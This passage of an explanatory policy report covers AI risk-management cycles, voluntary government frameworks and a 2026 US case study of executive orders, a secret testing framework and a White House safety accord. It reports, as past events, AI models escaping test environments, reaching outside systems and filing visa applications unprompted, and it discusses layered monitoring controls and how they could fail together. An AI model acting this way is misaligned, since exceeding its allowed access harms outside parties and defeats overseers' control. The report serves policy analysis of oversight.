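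Annual reviews alone are too slow for the current pace of AI development. California's 30-day deadline for justifying changes also lets a developer loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule, and explain why four weeks later. Anthropic goes further than California requires by promising to publish a revised policy and a record of the changes by the day the policy takes effect.

SB 53 may also discourage precise promises. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to "block 97 of 100 attacks". OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document separate from their main safety policy, so the fines probably don't apply to their more ambitious commitments. Legislators could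 reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying which thresholds and standards a framework must state in measurable terms.

### Measuring whether the cycle works

A developer can follow every procedure and still learn nothing. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Four simple measures would help show whether the cycle leads to better decisions:

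| Measure | How to calculate it | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to notify | Median days from the event to the first notice to those affected | Start the clock at discovery |
| Corrective actions closed | Actions that passed a test by their deadline ÷ all actions due | Set only easy actions |
| Repeated incidents | Incidents with a cause that an earlier correction covered ÷ all incidents | Define causes very narrowly |
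| Traceable revisions | Revisions that cite specific evidence ÷ all revisions | Attach a citation to a decision already made |

The developer should report the time before discovery separately from the time after it. A long delay after discovery suggests a problem with the developer's managers or lawyers, which better monitoring won't fix.

A high closure rate can hide the fact that the most important actions are still open. If a developer closes 18 of 20 actions, its rate is 90%, but the remaining two may be the ones that would isolate its test machines. The developer should therefore also publish the age and severity of the oldest open action. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and address open actions, so outsiders can't tell how many remain.

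Repeated incidents are the most direct evidence that a correction failed. Anthropic's visa applications in May and August would count as a repeat if the company had found and corrected the first batch before the second. The numbers will usually be small, however, so a fall from two repeats in eight incidents to one in eight could easily be luck.

A developer has to be able to trace each revision to the evidence for it, and each serious finding to a revision or a written decision to change nothing. Suppose a developer makes 12 revisions in a year and cites evidence for 9 of them, or 75%. In the same year its red teams, monitors and investigators produce 40 serious findings, but only 10 lead to a revision or a written decision. The 75% figure doesn't reveal that the other 30 led to neither. To check how many findings get a response, an outside reviewer can draw 20 at random from the developer's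 records and ask what it did about each.

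## Setting up the cycle in a voluntary government framework

A developer that runs its own cycle decides which threats to study, which findings deserve a response and whether outsiders may check its work. A government that wants to influence those decisions but has no law to rely on can offer a voluntary framework, a procedure that developers may join or follow but are not legally required to. The main examples come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the G7 and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In 2026 the White House returned to the voluntary approach with Executive Order 14409 and an accord with developers.

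### What the government has to decide

Suppose a government wants developers to manage the threat from the ransomware gang in the earlier example. It has to decide who writes the threat model, since neither the developer nor the police know enough to write it alone.

Someone then has to set the threshold. A developer can choose one that its next model will stay under, while an official who has never run the test may choose one that is meaningless. A workable compromise is for the developer to propose a threshold and for officials to publish their opinion of it.

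The government also has to specify what information is shared, who receives it and what the sender gets in return. It has to decide what triggers a revision of the developers' rules and of its own document, which can go out of date just as quickly.

Finally, the government has to decide what happens to a developer that declines to join. It can refuse to buy from that developer or publish a list of those that have joined, but it can't impose a fine. None of the six frameworks described here penalizes developers for staying out.

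### Methods for any organisation

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is for organisations of every size and in every sector, divides risk management into four functions. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. Under "map", the hospital describes how staff will use the summaries and who could be harmed, such as a patient whose allergy goes unmentioned. Under "measure", it might count how many of 500 summaries leave out an allergy. Under "manage", it decides whether a nurse must check each summary and what to do after a mistake. "Govern" applies throughout and includes naming the person who can switch the system off.

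The functions cover the whole cycle, but the organisation using them supplies all the content. NIST says an organisation should stop developing a system whose risks are unacceptable, but deliberately leaves the organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable. NIST also says the organisation should tell affected communities about incidents, but names no government office to notify.

NIST calls the framework a "living document" and originally expected a formal review by 2028. In July 2025, the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has said it is working on a revised version, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. At the current pace, AI capabilities would have doubled more than four times in the sixteen months since the order. A new administration is entitled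 to its own priorities, but the changes it ordered have little to do with what anyone has learned about AI, and a change of government doesn't show that misinformation has become less harmful.

NIST has been quicker to add supplements. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026. Supplements are a sensible way to keep a general framework useful because the four functions can stay the same while the threats change.

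Japan's economy and communications ministries built their AI Guidelines for Business around this cycle, an approach they call "agile governance". A company analyses its surroundings and risks, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, operates the system and evaluates the result. It repeats these steps quickly and continuously.

The company can go back to either the system's design or the risk analysis. If the hospital finds that its nurses skip the checks, it redesigns the system but keeps its goals. If patients start sending in notes written by their own AI models, the system's surroundings have changed, so the hospital has to repeat the risk analysis and perhaps set new goals. This distinction is useful because organisations often keep repairing a system when the real problem is an outdated goal.

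The ministries also revise their own document. They issued the first version in April 2024 and another a year later, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) dates version 1.2 to 31 March 2026. This is a better record than NIST's, but yearly updates are still slow. Under the guidelines, developers, providers and business users should share information with one another, which the hospital needs because it can't test for weaknesses that only the developer knows about. But each company chooses its own goals and review dates, and ignoring the guidelines breaks no law. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but sets no fines.

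### Guidance for frontier developers

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is narrower. The government published it days before the first AI safety summit as a "potential menu" for the few organisations at the frontier, and stressed that it was not policy. Six of its nine processes matched promises companies had made to the White House that July.

"Responsible capability scaling" is the process closest to the risk-management cycle. The developer assesses a model's risks, sets thresholds, commits in advance to safeguards for each one, reassesses the residual risk, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. It should define each threshold precisely enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. It can also set lower "buffer" thresholds to leave a margin. Further training or access to new tools can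 prompt a new assessment, even if the developer hasn't released a new model.

The developer should notify the relevant authorities when a model meets a threshold and again before deployment, once the safeguards are in place. In the ransomware example, the developer would notify them when its model produced 14 working attacks and again after the red team had tested the filter. The first notice is more useful, because officials who know about the gang can still influence the filter's design. But the process doesn't require officials to reply, so a developer could follow it fully without learning anything from the government.

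NIST addressed similar topics in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it issued as a draft in July 2024 and again in January 2025. Its seven objectives, which cover a model from planning to use, are for the developer to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, manage it before release, collect and respond to information about misuse after release, and report publicly on its practices. Under the guidance, the developer describes the likely attackers and decides how much risk is too much.

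Of the six, these drafts are probably the closest to a working manual for the misuse side of the cycle. They help much less when nobody is misusing the model, as in the escapes of summer 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA addressed that gap in October with voluntary incident practices, which include notifying the government. NIST is also adding detail on measurement. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft about testing how much AI adds to what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

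### Promises and public reports

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and the number later rose to twenty. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

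The companies set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The leading developers still use their own thresholds two and a half years later.

Companies also promised to be open with the public, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors such as their home governments. The commitments don't specify which details to share. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question. Relying on home governments leaves out most of the people at risk. If an American developer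 warns the US government about a model that can attack water systems, a water company in Kenya learns of it only if the US government passes the warning on.

A company that changes its approach must publicly explain why. But the signatories did not promise to report incidents, and no one is responsible for checking whether they keep their commitments.

In October 2023, the G7 countries instead agreed on a code of conduct through their Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks throughout a model's life, looking for misuse after release, and sharing information about incidents with companies, governments and researchers. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports on how organisations apply the code. Participants all fill in the same questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers, which they can update yearly. Twenty organisations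 took part in the first round.

Developers all answer the same questions, so their practices are much easier to compare than if each published a framework with its own structure. However, they report on themselves, and nobody audits the answers. The code sets no thresholds, so a developer can describe its tests at length without revealing what result would stop a release. Yearly reports are also too slow for incidents.

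In all six designs, the developer or other organisation identifies the threats, sometimes with outside advice. The other choices differ more:

| Framework | Who sets thresholds | Who receives information | What prompts a revision | Link it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Each organisation | Affected people and business partners | Monitoring and feedback | From a bad test result to a required response |
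| NIST misuse drafts | The developer | Mainly the public | Signs of misuse after release | From an escape or accident to a new threat model |
| UK emerging processes | The developer, after consulting others | The government, before deployment | New tools, further training or unexpected findings | From a warning to an official reply |
| Seoul commitments | The developer, with some government input | The public, and home governments for sensitive details | New science, with public reasons | From an incident to a report |
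| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | Nobody | The public | A yearly update | From an assessment to a release decision |
| Japan's guidelines | Each company | Business partners and others with a stake | An evaluation or a change in surroundings | From one company's lesson to the rest of the industry |

A government could combine the best parts without much drafting. It could take the double notice from the UK, the promise to give reasons from Seoul, the common questionnaire from the OECD and the two return points from Japan. It would still have to draft its own rule requiring the official to reply, since none of the six contains one.

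### Why governments choose voluntary forms

The most obvious reason to use a voluntary framework is that it can be set up faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had about nine months to publish their frameworks.

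Governments also need developers' knowledge. NIST drafted its risk framework over several rounds of public comment and workshops, and companies tend to speak more freely when the result can't lead to a fine. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment without designing everything to reduce their legal risk. This flexibility matters because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best.

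A voluntary document should also be easier to revise, because an agency can change it without a vote in parliament. Japan has used this freedom much more than NIST has, so the advantage depends on the agency having the staff and permission to make revisions.

Many of these bodies had little choice but to make their frameworks voluntary. NIST writes standards but has no power to enforce them. Summit hosts can't bind companies headquartered abroad, and a president usually needs Congress to impose new duties on developers. Binding rules can also disappear faster than voluntary promises. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, while the companies' 2023 promises to the White House stayed in place.

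### The developer that stays out

The main objection to a voluntary framework is that it attracts the developers who need it least. Suppose five careful developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a serious incident, and a sixth has a 5% chance. Together they can expect 0.1 incidents a year. If the five careful ones join a framework that halves their risk, the total falls to 0.075, a drop of only a quarter even though five of the six developers have joined. The drop could be smaller for misuse, because a criminal whom the five turn away can go to the sixth.

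Developers that stay out can also change how those that join behave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a developer that spends on safety, so when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026 fit this argument well. The paper also points out that the companies design the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the result by themselves.

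Supporters of voluntary frameworks reply that procurement, reputation and later law can give them force.

Procurement can give developers a financial reason to join. If joining costs a developer $20 million a year and opens up government contracts that bring in $50 million of profit, the developer will probably join. This only works if the government makes membership a condition of the contract. A developer that sells nothing to the government would still face only the cost of joining, so an American or British purchasing rule would have little effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek, which give away capable models.

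The evidence on reputation is mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when a poor one makes it harder to hire people or deal with regulators. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded nine companies on safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said more than half had answered its survey, after showing almost no interest at first. But xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all received failing grades, were among the four that didn't respond. Reputation seems to have least influence on the companies with the worst ratings, though not answering may itself have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety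 controls.

The best of the three replies is that later laws can build on voluntary work. The companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice now build on those documents. NIST's work is gaining legal weight in a similar way. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns clients that another voluntary NIST profile could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

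A law can bind developers that never joined the government's voluntary framework, as long as they do business where the law applies, but it also carries over the voluntary framework's faults. If companies wrote vague thresholds when compliance was voluntary, a law that simply requires them to follow their own frameworks will enforce those vague thresholds. A government that expects to legislate later should therefore insist on measurable wording from the start, even though fewer companies may sign.

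### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies eventually signed. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares safety information with governments. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

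The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Promise | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |
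| Protect model weights | Average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |

Companies did best where the promise matched their commercial interests, since every company wants to advertise what its model can do. They did badly on sharing information with governments, which is what a government most needs for its part of the cycle. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST centre that later became CAISI.

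Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke almost half of their promises. A company may protect its weights well and, for good reason, say little about how. Scores can also be too high, because some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio without making models that produce either. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since some would have done the same things without signing.

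The researchers attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor the results. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each one. Such a report would take little effort, and it would show whether a company that had published nothing about a commitment had acted on it.

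The evidence from Seoul is more encouraging about simple promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The February deadline probably helped, although companies also knew that European rules were coming. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing.

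The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitment by the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it often remains unclear whether companies follow the frameworks they publish, and proposes that outsiders check.

The promise to explain changes is easier to test, because old and new versions of many frameworks are public. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and compared each material change with the company's account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, the account did not disclose both the specific commitment that changed and the direction of the change. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment also counts as disclosure. Three-quarters of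 the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings out of their accounts more often than strengthenings (70% versus 52%).

An AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But most of Zhu's corrections favoured the companies. As a simple remedy, a government could ask every signatory for a marked-up copy of each revised policy and a list of the important changes, with a reason for each. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision since version 2.2 of its policy, so readers can find each edit.

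Companies' most demanding promise, to pause at specified danger thresholds, has held up worst. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier versions of it. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own February announcement supports their finding on the largest of these changes. The Seoul text lets a company's approach "evolve" if it gives public reasons, so Anthropic could argue that it kept its promise to explain changes even though it retreated from its promise to pause. A stricter text would let companies change their methods freely but require notice, perhaps 60 days, before they withdraw a commitment not to deploy.

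### Which countries can collect the evidence

Governments have also left parts of their own work in the cycle unfinished. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. Its researchers used public information up to 31 August to rate each country on 22 indicators, which covered both legal and voluntary arrangements.

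| Arrangement | Share of countries where it is relatively stable |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40% |
| Exchanging risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

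About 16 of the 24 countries have an established process for updating their standards, but only about six have one for learning of the incidents and near misses that should prompt an update. Ten or more countries may therefore revise their standards regularly without learning what went wrong.

The assessment omits confidential channels between developers and security agencies, which the researchers could not count, and the American incident practices, which came out after the cut-off date. The researchers chose the 24 countries for their own analysis, and 13 are high-income, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. An arrangement that looks stable on paper may receive very few reports.

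Incident reporting is nevertheless one of the cheaper gaps to fill. A government needs a published address, a short form, and someone on duty who knows which agencies to call. It also needs to give companies something in return, such as a monthly summary of other developers' near misses, or they will have little reason to report events that no law covers. With a dedicated address, OpenAI's late letter about the Medicare breach would at least have gone to someone whose job was to act on it.

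## The United States from June to December 2026: a worked case

In the second half of 2026, the US government built a voluntary framework of its own while developers' models were breaking out of their test environments. It went through all three steps of the cycle, though not in order:

| Date | Event | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Response to models' growing ability to hack |
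| Summer | Developers disclose that their models reached outside systems | Identification |
| 3 August | An official confirms that a voluntary testing framework is final | Response |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | Response to the incidents, and revision of the threat model |
| 15 October | A new task force adopts its charter and commissions a study of AI risk | Identification |
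| October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish their incident practices | Response |
| 3 December | The task force and the six companies agree on deadlines | Revision of the accord |

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, was nearly stricter. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The request for government access to advanced models before release fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

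The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from duplicating one another's searches, check which reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and distribute the repairs.

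Suppose three companies' models each report 500 flaws in the same operating system. All three lists share 200 flaws, and each of the others appears on only one list. Without coordination, the maintainers have 1,500 reports to read. Merging the lists leaves 1,100, and if half of those are false alarms, removing them before they reach the maintainers leaves 550. The maintainers still have to write 550 repairs. The order doesn't require the clearinghouse to publish how many flaws it has found or repaired, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it works.

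The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which officials help choose. Anthropic used this kind of staged access for Mythos in the spring. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Elsewhere, though, the order mentions rural hospitals,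 community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get access to covered models.

Thirty days is long enough to measure what a model can do, since METR needs one to two weeks for its own tests. It is too short to repair many of the flaws the model finds. But a longer wait is worse for the developer, because capabilities at the frontier grow by about 20% in 30 days and nearly 80% in 90. The order also allows a period of "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only three days.

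The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and still release its model after NSA tells it the model is dangerous.

The order mainly addresses people who misuse models. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to do so without instructions. The government gets access to a model shortly before release, but an agent that escapes during a test can cause harm before anyone asks the NSA to examine it. The benchmark also doesn't cover biology.

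### The unpublished framework and the case for secrecy

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers mostly did not get a preview.

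By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations...*). On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished the next day. The nonprofit Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages of records through its lawsuit. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

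There are good reasons to classify some of this material. A hacking benchmark may contain unpatched software vulnerabilities, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. A developer could train its model to fail published test questions to stay below the threshold. NSA also has information about foreign hackers that it can't disclose, and a benchmark that ignored this information would match the real threat less well.

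Those reasons apply to test questions, detailed results and intelligence, but hardly to the procedure for submitting a model, how long officials take to answer, or who chooses the partners. ARI concedes that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The letter goes too far in suggesting that the process lets the government deny the public access to a model, since the order rules out licensing. Its point about Congress is stronger, because legislators can't sensibly turn a framework into law without reading it.

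Whether to publish the threshold itself is a harder question, because publishing it would help developers prepare, but a developer could then aim to score just below it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a plain description of the threshold, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and keep the tests classified.

Classification also makes it hard for a developer to contest a designation. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", promises developers the results only "as appropriate", and sets no time limit for an answer. Suppose a developer's evaluators find that its model can attack only programs whose source code it can read, and NSA's benchmark supplied the source code. The developer could reasonably argue that the model's score overstates the danger, but only if it knew how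 the test worked. A designation may also have consequences the order doesn't mention. WSGR Data Advisor considers a designated model a strong candidate for export controls.

A secret threshold also interferes with planning, because a developer can't calculate how early to start building safeguards without knowing the threshold. The threshold can also change, and the law firm DWT (2026) warns that the government may have discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. Zhu found that companies often fail to mention weakened commitments when they revise public documents, and outsiders couldn't spot the same omission in a classified one.

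Fixing most of these problems would require little disclosure. A few employees with security clearances could read the results, a second official could reconsider disputed designations, and NSA could commit to answering within ten working days. The agency could also publish the number of designations each quarter and the date of any change to the threshold, without revealing the threshold.

### The accord of 29 September

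The incidents of that summer, in which models from four developers escaped their test environments, exposed a threat that the June order had hardly addressed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some OpenAI staff may have identified the threat in time, but executives failed to respond.

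On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The last column applies them to the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake:

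| Layer | What the company should do | How it might have helped with the visa applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways | Let the test machine reach only the practice form |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Try to reach an outside website from the test machine |
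| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Read a random sample of the test logs |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes the faults | Ask whether the fault behind the May filings still existed in August |

All four layers can fail together. If the controls don't record an agent's network connections, the internal team, the auditor and the board will all read logs that show no sign of an incident. An auditor who can run new tests might find the gap, but one who only reads the company's documents probably won't.

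The accord covers more threats than the June order, since it mentions biological and chemical risks as well as hacking and unintended access. But it does not specify how capable a model may become before a company has to stop, and it originally had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six signatories.

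### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; and Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

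The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic makes the summer's incidents part of the government's own work on identifying threats. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

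That week, after learning of the visa applications, the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". There was not yet a system to receive the reports. Michael's job is to build one that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. To be useful, it will need a clear definition of what to report, a time limit, and a rule that someone must reply.

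Michael's system will also have to overcome companies' fear of what the government might do with their reports. The Force has no legal powers of its own, but its leaders have power in their other jobs. Ferguson, who helps lead the Force, also heads the FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael could reduce this fear as aviation did, by having a separate office collect the reports and remove names before passing on the lessons.

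The FTC, which Ferguson leads, is also investigating METR. A signatory may therefore worry about hiring METR as its outside evaluator, even though the accord encourages companies to hire evaluators.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. One American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. It has this power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, oversees its rules. An AI version without legal backing could expel a developer but could not stop it from training models.

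### The dates agreed on 3 December

The six companies and the Force met again on 3 December and added dates to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
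| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

This is an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether each company has announced a roadmap, and can ask the company who its auditor is. The companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date, but the consequences of missing a deadline remain unclear (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026).

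The order of the dates is awkward. Auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they will have little to audit against. If a board committee meets on 31 January, the standards may have taken effect that day, in which case the committee can check only that they exist. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says that companies "will aim to" hold this meeting, which is weaker than its wording on the standards.

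The auditors have no deadline. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive its first findings the following autumn, by which time capabilities would have grown more than fivefold. Requiring a first report, with a public summary, by 31 March would fix this. The companies would also need to decide what the controls must monitor. The White House refers to "critical areas", but the full definition is not yet settled, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor.

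At the meeting, the Force and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is a useful model for other classified subjects, because officials can publish a conclusion without explaining how to carry out an attack.

### Which loops have closed

A loop closes when something the government or a company has learned leads to a working change. The growth figures here assume that capabilities double every 3.6 months:

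| Link | Time taken | Growth in capability | Owner | Deadline | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the June order to a testing framework | 60 days | 1.5-fold | Several agencies; NSA's director for designations | 1 August, met | Small parts, after a lawsuit |
| From a software flaw to a repair | Not public | Unknown | Treasury | 2 July to form the clearinghouse; none for repairs | None required |
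| From the summer's incidents to the accord | About two months or more | At least 1.4-fold | White House | None | The accord's text |
| From the accord to minimum standards | 124 days, if on time | 2.2-fold | Each company | 31 January | Roadmaps only |
| From a new incident to a government warning | System still to come in October | Unknown | Emil Michael | Apparently none beyond the charter's 120 days | None required |
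| From an audit finding to a correction | Not started | Unknown | Each company's board committee | None | None required |
| From the incidents to a revised June framework | No visible start | Unknown | Nobody named | None | None |

The government finished its framework in sixty days, a small fraction of the four years that the EU needed for its AI Act. Two months of growth in AI capabilities is tolerable if the framework leaves a safety margin. But the risk management cycle is complete only when a test under the framework changes what a developer does, and outsiders have no record that would show whether this has happened.

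The response to the summer's incidents was slower. The White House finalised its framework weeks after AI agents breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Minimum standards for preventing a repeat are due on 31 January, at least six months after the breaches. Capabilities will have grown at least threefold in that time.

A six-month lag would require a very early warning. If the government reviewed the danger every quarter and then took six months to respond, capabilities would grow 5.7-fold in the worst case before the response was in place. For a danger at a time horizon of 100 hours, the warning threshold would have to be about 18 hours, and public models have already reached 27 hours. But companies don't have to wait for the government. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its isolation and monitoring during a two-week pause in August.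 The accord's standards should therefore matter most for signatories that have done less, as long as the minimum isn't lowered to match the company with the weakest controls.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. The order requires agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, which implies updating it, but only to "design" the framework. Nobody has a clear duty to ask whether government access should begin during internal testing, although the summer's escapes strongly suggest that it should. The Force could assign that question to a named official before its charter's 120 days run out, and publish the answer.

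### Voluntary or binding rules

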